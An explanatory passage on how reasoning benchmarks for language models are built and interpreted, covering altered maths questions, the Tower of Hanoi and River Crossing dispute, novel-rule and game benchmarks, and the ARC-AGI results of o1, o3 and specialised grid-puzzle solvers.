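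School mathematics is a more doubtful case. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 arithmetic questions from GSM8K, a well-known public benchmark, into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. For example, "Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5" might become "Tariq has 7 boxes of 13 marbles and gives away 28." Both versions require one multiplication and one subtraction. *GSM-Symbolic* tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the new versions, and suggested that the models were limited in logical reasoning.

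But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as 7 × 13 − 28 is harder than 4 × 6 − 5. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger than in the originals. They retested 20 of the models with a method that treats the 50 versions of a question as related, since a model that struggles with one version will probably struggle with the others. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, and the larger numbers could explain the change in 4 of those. The retest did not cover the harder variants with irrelevant clauses. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the retest bears on the original claim but does not show how newer models would do.

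### Generating larger and larger puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses when puzzles get big enough. They used four puzzles with fixed rules and varied only the size. Testers can generate as many such puzzles as they want, so there is no list of test items to leak. Simulators checked every move, which showed where a solution first went wrong.

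One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With two disks, the solver moves the small one to the middle peg, the large one to the third, and the small one on top of it, for a total of three moves. With three disks, the solver moves the top two to the middle peg in three moves, moves the largest to the third, and moves the other two on top of it in three more, for a total of seven. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023, but the method stays the same.

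Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' drop began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Even putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

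Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple team had tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. Mathematicians had already shown that such a crossing is impossible, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

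Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tests ran into limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. He concedes that most models failed before nine disks, but thinks they chose to stop, since some wrote that they would cut the list of moves short to keep the answer from getting too long. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

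In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing tests with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They point out that models typically made their first mistake early, for example around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A limit on output can't explain a mistake that early. On River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

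Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results partly support each side. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. With 100 pairs, the solution takes 197 crossings but no thought after the first few, because one pair can take each of the others across in turn. The model had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to its difficulty.

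On the Tower of Hanoi, the same team asked the model for only a few moves at a time, which removes any problem with output length. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits weren't the whole cause.

Another possible cause is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make an error, and a single illegal move ruins a solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however large the puzzle. It would solve the puzzle with five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, with seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and with nine disks (511 moves) less than 1% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

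*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its version of the puzzle always has ten disks, labelled in random order so that a model can't recite a stored solution. The model has to give only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, and the curve fitted a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't help, because such errors still add up across requests.

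Shojaee and colleagues checked one source of random error. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and when the team switched this off for DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. The errors could still come from elsewhere in the model. Accumulated errors seem less likely to explain River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

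Newer results make it less plausible that models are generally unable to carry out long solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) notes that the best models' success rate on the Tower of Hanoi plummeted after five or six disks, but it reports a million-step solution without a mistake. Twenty disks take just over a million moves. Corrêa and colleagues gave models no outside tools in their planning study, yet several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 that used ordinary names. If the models that solved these tasks have a limit, it is well beyond the one in the Apple study.

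### New rules and new games

A designer can also make up the rules. *KOR-Bench* (2024) has 125 rules, 25 in each of five categories, and ten problems for each rule. People wrote the rules by hand and modified them so that they would not appear in common training data. A rule might define *a* ◇ *b* as *a* times *b*, minus the smaller of the two numbers. To find 4 ◇ (2 ◇ 3), the solver first works out 2 ◇ 3, which is 6 − 2 = 4, and then 4 ◇ 4, which is 16 − 4 = 12. The benchmark tests only whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, because the question states the rule instead of leaving the solver to discover it, as an ARC puzzle does.

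Formal logic also allows problems with no familiar content. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a suite of tests called ProofGrid, which includes writing, checking and repairing proofs. Most of the tasks use a small formal language that fits in a short prompt and whose symbols have no meaning outside the problem. A very simple task might be to derive *Q* from "*P*" and "if *P* then *Q*". Arkoudas and Batzoglou say they want to test fluid rather than crystallized intelligence. They also avoid very long solutions, because they think that puzzles that require them, like the Tower of Hanoi, test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

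On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. Their scores on MATH 500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems, were much closer together, between 87.6% and 91.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest for school students but only 6% on one of ProofGrid's harder tasks, where o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report rapid progress among newer models, but no model yet solves the hardest tasks.

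Strong contest results evidently don't guarantee strong results on abstract proofs. The contest and the proofs also differ in difficulty and in the kind of answer they require, so this comparison is less direct than one between familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. The notation may also be new to a model, but it expresses a familiar kind of logic.

A game can require the player to discover the rules as well as use them. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), Ying and colleagues proposed using new games to test whether a system can quickly build a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work. They want the games to be new in structure and not just in appearance, easy for people to grasp, and varied in what the player has to learn and how.

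AutumnBench follows these criteria. Its 129 problems, described in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), take place in two-dimensional grid worlds. The player first explores a world and then takes a separate test of what it has learned. For example, clicking on a cloud might make rain fall, and a plant might grow by one cell whenever rain touches it. After exploring this world, the player should be able to predict what will happen if the cloud moves away from the plant before the next click. Because the test is separate from the exploration, it is harder to succeed by clicking until something works.

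Not everything in AutumnBench is new, however. Some worlds resemble old Atari video games, and one is based on Nim, a game with a well-known winning strategy. People learn the controls from an interactive tutorial while reasoning models get a text description, so results also depend on how the game is presented. The same is true of ARC-AGI-3 and the Witness benchmark, which also use games.

### What stays familiar

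Altering a task controls for memorized answers, but much less well for memorized methods. Column addition works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, and a model that knows how to solve Blocksworld can still use that method once it recognizes the puzzle under its new names. In the planning study, Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld with the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and building the target stacks from scratch. A small gap in performance between the original and altered versions is therefore evidence that a skill doesn't depend on surface details, but not that the model could have worked out the skill for itself.

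A generator protects against leaked test items, but developers can train on its output. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training models to correct their mistakes, uses 9,132 generated Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 12 blocks, 30% of which were kept for testing. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models trained on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. On 12 disks, one type of model got at least 99.75% of the tokens right, although the accuracy of its full solutions varied between training runs. So a model can do well on puzzles larger than any it has seen because it has practised smaller ones. To interpret a good score, readers need to know whether the developer used the same generator, or a similar one, in training.

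New rules and games protect best against memorized methods, but only while they remain new, and they take a lot of work to make. They also usually have no familiar version for comparison, so when a model fails at a new game, it is unclear whether the cause is the game's unfamiliarity or its difficulty. Testing people on the same game helps to separate these explanations, which is one reason to prefer games that people find easy.

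## What did ARC-AGI-1 show about the first reasoning models?

ARC Prize's claim of early detection comes from a short episode in late 2024. Language models had done badly on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. Then, in December, ARC Prize announced that an unreleased OpenAI model, now known as o3-preview, had solved about three-quarters of the semi-private tasks, and more when it could use more computation.

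### Four years of low scores

From 2020 to 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly by training bigger base models on more data. Scores on other benchmarks kept rising, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly rose. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, close to 0% for GPT-4, and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

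Chollet explains the low scores by comparing a language model to a store of millions of small programs, where the model responds to a prompt by fetching one program and running it. On his account, base models had many programs but could not combine them into a new one for a new task. For example, a model might have one program for rotating a shape and another for recolouring it, but fail a task that requires rotating only the shapes that touch a red cell and then recolouring them by size.

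Having to read the grids as digits may also have held the models back. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas took a task that o1-mini could solve and duplicated every row and column. The rule stayed the same, but o1-mini consistently failed the enlarged version. If such failures are common, some of the later improvement may have come from models keeping better track of digits.

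Chollet's summary understates how much scores rose before reasoning models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic that scored 14% in 2024. The starting point is also uncertain, because ARC Prize created the semi-private tasks only in 2024 and Chollet doesn't say which tasks GPT-3 attempted.

Later base models support his main point, however. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick all scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 scored 10.3% in ARC Prize's table of March 2025. Grok 3 scored 5.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 4.4% in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published that June.

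### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. A day later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave these scores:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
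| o1-mini | Yes | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not clearly separate the first reasoning models from earlier models. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than the company's older model, but it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only four tasks out of 100 on the semi-private set and by about one task out of 400 on the public set. Differences that small could easily be chance. The smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, scored below Claude. Running time distinguished o1-preview from Claude more clearly, since o1-preview took 70 hours on the public tasks, compared with 30 minutes for Claude.

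ARC Prize thought that repeated reasoning steps helped a model adapt to new tasks, but concluded that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. In its view, this was still the old approach of fitting a curve to training data. ARC Prize also asked why o1 had improved so much more in mathematics and programming than on ARC-AGI-1.

The full version of o1, released on 5 December, did better. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports semi-private scores of 20.5% at low reasoning effort, 31% at medium and 35% at high, at $0.43 to $1.31 per task. At high effort, o1 scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 that ARC Prize considered competitive with o1, scored only 15.8%, roughly the same as the best non-reasoning model.

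### The o3-preview result

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize presented the o3-preview results together with OpenAI. ARC Prize had tested the model at two settings that OpenAI chose. The settings differed in the number of samples (separate runs through the same problem).

| Samples per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Tokens per semi-private task | Minutes per semi-private task |
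|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | 13.8 |

Even with six samples per task, o3-preview solved more than twice as many semi-private tasks as o1 did at high effort. On the public tasks, it also scored well above the 60% average that LeGris and colleagues found for online workers given two attempts.

OpenAI did not explain how the system chose an answer from its many samples. A common method is to pick the most frequent answer. Suppose a model finds the right grid in 300 of 1,024 samples, and the other samples are scattered over hundreds of different wrong grids. The right grid is by far the most frequent answer, although the model is wrong most of the time. With only six samples, there is a 44% chance that the right grid turns up once or not at all, and then it can't stand out from the wrong ones. This would explain why more samples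 help and why the returns diminish. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples took about 170 times as much computation and raised the semi-private score by 12 points.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, and Chollet said he couldn't tell how much of the score came from ARC data. Comparing o3-preview with GPT-4o therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the new method.

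### What the test cost

ARC Prize has revised its estimate of the cost twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure for the cheaper setting, $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. For the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize's figures have changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Assumed price per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
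|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The March figure for 1,024 samples comes from press reports, including BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. *ARC-AGI-2*, published two months later, gives a figure of $20,000.

ARC Prize changed the price it assumed per token, while the number of tokens stayed the same. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize used other models' prices, and none of the cost figures is what OpenAI actually spent. In March it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, and in December to that of o3-pro, which costs $80 per million tokens. The first two prices in the table are the costs divided by the number of tokens.

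The choice of price also affects the leaderboard ranking and estimates of how far costs have fallen. ARC Prize placed the 75.7% result first on its public leaderboard because the run had cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the March price, the same run would have cost about $20,000. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) calculate that the cost of a high score fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 per task for o3-preview to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the drop to systems drawing fewer samples in parallel. With the March price for o3-preview, the drop would be nearly 3,000-fold.

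At any of these prices, o3-preview cost far more than a person, whom Chollet said ARC Prize could pay about $5 per task.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort, far below the scores of 75.7% and 87.5% from December 2024.

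At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not count this as a score because the tasks answered first tended to be easier. By June, ARC Prize had a complete run, in which o3 at high effort scored 60.8% for $0.50 per task.

ARC Prize listed five differences between the two versions, mostly on OpenAI's word:

- The released o3 was a different model.
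- It could process images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It had less test-time compute available.
- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though it had probably met some indirectly because they are public.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

Since all five changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the lower scores. The lower scores are still better evidence of progress in one respect. The released model reached 60.8% without direct training on ARC tasks or thousands of dollars of computation per task, while o1 had reached 35% at the same effort setting. So neither the ARC training nor the huge number of samples can account for all of the improvement over o1. Anyone could also test the released model.

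### What OpenAI disclosed and what Chollet inferred

OpenAI said little about how its reasoning models worked. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to use a chain of thought productively, and that the model could write a long one before answering.

ARC Prize's account of the training is partly guesswork. In this account, the model writes many chains of thought for problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer. Training then makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. After many rounds, the model should get better at choosing its next step and noticing its own mistakes. For problems that a computer can't check, ARC Prize supposed that people had labelled the reasoning.

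Chollet suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that o3-preview searched through many possible chains of thought while answering, with a second model judging which ones looked promising. This was perhaps similar to how the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. He described each chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, and thought that searching for a good one let the system combine pieces of knowledge in a way that base models could not.

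OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a reposted press article, quotes him describing o1 as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning and saying that o3 scaled this up further. On this account, the model writes one long chain of thought in which it tries ideas and abandons the bad ones, without a separate search program.

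The token counts are consistent with repeated sampling. At the low-compute setting, o3-preview used 335,000 tokens per task for six samples, or about 56,000 per sample. At the high-compute setting, it used 57 million for 1,024 samples, again about 56,000 per sample. So the extra computation went into more runs of the same length. This doesn't rule out a search within each run, but the gain from 75.7% to 87.5% doesn't require one. By comparison, o1 used about 22,000 tokens per task at high effort.

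ARC Prize changed its view of whether o1 used search. In September 2024 it speculated that o1 searched or backtracked over its reasoning while answering. By January 2025 it listed o1 as a system without search and o3-preview as one that combined search with sampling. It admitted that it had to speculate because OpenAI had kept the details secret.

Chollet also believed that such models depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. DeepSeek soon provided a test of this by training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and R1 with some human-labelled reasoning as well. R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1 and R1 scored 15.8%, a difference of about two tasks. The human examples evidently made little difference at that level, although both models scored far below o3-preview.

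### How people read the result at the time

Chollet called the result a breakthrough and a qualitative change from earlier language models. He thought o3-preview could adapt to new tasks, and that GPT-4 could not have matched its result with any amount of extra computation. But he did not think it was AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, including about 9% of the public ones with 1,024 samples. He expected its score to drop below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was still in preparation, while a smart person would score over 95%.

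Chollet's warning about ARC-AGI-2 was right and, if anything, too mild. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on it with six samples, and perhaps 15% to 20% with far more computation. The released o3 scored below 3% at low and medium effort. But Chollet overestimated how well people would do, if he meant ordinary people, since the average tester scored about 60%.

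Others treated the score as a measure of how close AI was to AGI, as the benchmark's name suggests. When the released model did worse, The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, as if the puzzles measured how much AGI a model had. ARC Prize encouraged such readings to some extent. In January 2025, it described o3-preview as the first practical system that could adapt in a general way to unfamiliar problems, and complained that the mainstream press had largely ignored it.

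The news article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called o3's result "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, objected to the training on ARC tasks because, as Kowatek reports, she thinks a solver shouldn't need much training on the domain. She suggested testing whether the system could handle variants of the tasks, or the same concepts outside ARC.

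The released o3's results partly address the objection about training, since it did well without being trained directly on the tasks. But they don't settle Mitchell's question of whether the skill carries over, because each hidden ARC puzzle has a new rule but uses the same kind of grids, colours and format as hundreds of published ones. By 2026, Chollet and colleagues described reasoning models as having "non-zero fluid intelligence" that remained tied to the models' existing knowledge.

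The score alone was also doubtful evidence of a new kind of model. Earlier in December 2024, the entrepreneur Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% by itself. His program, described in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, had Claude write up to 500 candidate solutions per task, tested them on the demonstrations, and refined the best ones. This specialised search around an older model scored about the same as the released o3 at medium effort.

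### Was it the only benchmark to identify the moment?

In March 2025, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" in late 2024 when AI systems began to do more than memorize. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly states that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when leading AI systems acquired fluid reasoning, which o1 and o3 had demonstrated.

Other tests had already shown a large improvement in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI said the model ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming on CodeForces and would have placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. It also said o1 beat experts with PhDs on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *OpenAI o1*, a summary of the announcement, reports that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems, compared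 with 12% for GPT-4o.

On ARC-AGI-1 at that point, o1-preview scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone watching for a new kind of model would have seen it in mathematics three months before it showed on the grid puzzles. Some people noticed it then. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter essay on the o1 models, called them a breakthrough after its author struggled to write puzzles they couldn't solve.

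This comparison is a little unfair to ARC-AGI-1, because OpenAI's best figures were for the full o1, which ARC Prize could not yet test. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that the preview version ranked only in the 62nd percentile on CodeForces. The full model later reached 35% on ARC-AGI-1. If ARC Prize had received the full model in September, its results would have looked more like a break from earlier progress, but the signal would still have been weaker than the AIME's and would have come no earlier.

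R1 is a cleaner case because ARC Prize tested the same model that DeepSeek did. On the AIME, the base model for R1-Zero and R1 scored about 40%, R1-Zero scored 71%, and R1 scored higher still. But on ARC-AGI-1, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so no one could have told from those scores alone that they were a new kind of model.

Mathematics and programming are the fields in which companies can most easily generate practice problems and check the answers, so ARC Prize could reply that a big gain there might mean only that the model had learned more standard ways of solving such problems. It made this point about o1 in September. On this view, ARC-AGI-1 detected something more general in December than the improvement in mathematics that the AIME had detected in September.

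The distinction is reasonable, but ARC-AGI-1 was not the only benchmark on which scores jumped in December. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. These problems require expert knowledge, so they don't isolate fluid reasoning.

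The claim is also partly circular. If mathematics results don't count as evidence of a move beyond memorization, the main evidence that the move happened in December is the ARC-AGI-1 score. Testing the claim independently would require other evidence that o3-preview could do a kind of reasoning that o1 could not. McAleese's description suggests instead that o3 did more of what o1 already did.

ARC Prize has also been inconsistent about o1. In September 2024 it described o1 as no departure from the old approach, but in 2026 it named o1 alongside o3 as a demonstration of fluid reasoning. If the later view is right, ARC-AGI-1 gave a faint signal of fluid reasoning in September 2024, and ARC Prize misread it.

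ARC Prize made a weaker, more defensible claim when it wrote in December 2025 that the benchmark had "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems, without adding that no other benchmark had. "Pinpointed" is still too strong, because scores rose gradually from o1-preview to o3. But ARC-AGI-1 did show that the gains extended beyond mathematics, science and programming, which the September 2024 announcement of o1-preview had left open. Even before o1 came out, the benchmark gave ARC Prize grounds for saying that bigger base models would not be enough. ARC Prize launched a competition in June 2024 partly to make this point, and no base model in its tables up to June 2025 scored above 14%.

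## Can a system score well on the grid puzzles without general reasoning?

Developers have built systems that can only solve grid puzzles, and by 2026 some of these scored well above the average person on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize took o3-preview's score as a sign that the model could adapt to new problems, but whether a high score shows this depends on how the system got it.

Three kinds of system might solve the puzzle in which coloured cells fall and stack up. The first saw this exact puzzle in training, so it has memorized the task and can repeat the answer. The second never saw it, but has learned the domain by practising on 100,000 other grid puzzles. In many of those, cells fell, spread, bounced or changed colour, so the system only needs to work out which of these familiar changes is happening. The third has general reasoning, so it would need little practice on grids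 and would do about as well on an unfamiliar card game.

Secret test tasks reveal whether a system has overfitted to particular tasks, but not whether it has overfitted to grid puzzles as a whole. Detecting that requires testing the system on a different kind of problem.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The first Kaggle competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner, icecuber, used brute-force search, trying chains of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the demonstrations. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 chains of two operations and 100 million chains of four, so the program can find only rules that take few library operations to express. The programmer also has to foresee which operations will be useful. Chollet's point about developers applies here, because the programmer did much of the generalizing by choosing the library.

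According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this style of search dominated for the next three years. By early 2024 the best score had risen only from about 20% to 33%.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program without any neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find programs that describe a puzzle briefly, and pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search towards likely candidates. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Icecuber had scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so a better search and better-chosen building blocks can apparently make some progress even on tasks designed to resist brute force.

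### Using a language model to write the programs

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replaced the hand-written library with GPT-4o's knowledge of Python. For each task, he showed the model the demonstrations and had it write thousands of short programs. He ran every program on the demonstration inputs and kept those that produced the right outputs. He also had GPT-4o try to repair some of the programs that came close. The programs he kept then produced the answers for the test input. This method solved a little over 40% of the semi-private tasks, while GPT-4o alone solved 5%.

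The method works because checking a program takes little compute. Suppose only one in a thousand of the model's programs is right. A single answer would almost always be wrong, but 5,000 programs have a better than 99% chance of including a right one, and checking them against the demonstrations helps to identify it. A wrong program sometimes passes this check too. For instance, the bottom-row rule for the falling-cells puzzle fits the first two demonstrations.

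Random Python code would almost never solve a task, so GPT-4o's guesses must have been fairly good. But the score doesn't show how few of those guesses were right.

Later versions needed fewer guesses. Jeremy Berman's program from December 2024 wrote at most 500 candidates per task. Chollet and colleagues report that in 2025 Berman switched from Python to instructions in plain English. Another entrant, Pang, wrote a program that built up a library of useful functions as it worked. A system called SOAR trained its language model on the system's own search attempts, which improved its guesses without hand-written operations or a stock of solutions.

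### Training on the puzzle during the test

Test-time training adjusts the model's weights on the puzzle it is about to solve, instead of searching for a program. If the puzzle has three demonstrations, one way to train is to hide the output of one, show the model the other two, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the hidden output better. The training can then be repeated with each of the other outputs hidden.

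Three demonstrations are very little to train on, so the developers multiply them by turning, mirroring and recolouring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way. A square grid can be turned or mirrored in eight ways, and the nine non-background colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so one puzzle yields almost three million versions. When the falling-cells puzzle is turned on its side, the cells slide sideways but still stop when they hit something. After training, the model typically answers several altered copies of the test input. The program then reverses the alterations and submits the most common answers.

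Entries using test-time training reached 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), such entries trained on public ARC tasks before the competition, then trained again on the test tasks during it.

In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports results for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with and without the second stage, test-time training. The model, which has 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 without test-time training and 47.75% with it. The higher figure also allows two answers per task and draws on 128 altered copies, so test-time training doesn't explain the whole difference.

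These methods transferred poorly to ARC-AGI-2, where the previous year's approaches initially scored in the low single digits. NVARC won the 2025 competition by adding many computer-generated puzzles to the test-time training of a 4-billion-parameter model. It solved 24% of the private tasks at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, MindsAI came third with 12.6%, and no other team reached 7%.

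| Competition | Benchmark | Winning method | Private tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Brute-force search | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Synthetic data and test-time training | 24% |

Nobody won the grand prize for reaching 85% in 2024 or 2025. Case and Danger later combined AlexNot with NVARC's entry and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The two methods probably solve partly different sets of tasks, since adding AlexNot improves a much stronger solver.

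Vahdati and colleagues compared systems with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The Kaggle winners lost 70% to 77% of their ARC-AGI-1 score on ARC-AGI-2, and most single commercial models lost 40% to 63%. This fits the idea that the Kaggle winners had learned more about the first set of puzzles than about solving puzzles in general. But they also ran on a small computing budget, which would have hurt them more on the harder tasks.

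### Small networks trained only on grid puzzles

Several recent systems attempt the puzzles without the knowledge that language models gain from billions of pages of text. One is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and was trained only on ARC-style puzzles. Sapient claimed a score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one handles details.

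ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then tested changes to parts of the system. Replacing its brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. Feeding the network's answer back into it for correction mattered much more. One round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

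When the model answers a test input, it receives only the input grid and an identification code for the puzzle, not the demonstrations, so it must learn during training which rule belongs to which code. Sapient therefore trained it on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation tasks, along with 560 other tasks. In the most revealing experiment, ARC Prize trained the model without the other tasks, and the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance came from fitting the particular puzzles in the test.

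The model did not memorize answers, although ARC Prize calls this memorizing solutions. Its training data left out the test outputs, and it had to work out each rule from the demonstrations, as any solver must. The trained model is still very limited, because it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't used in training.

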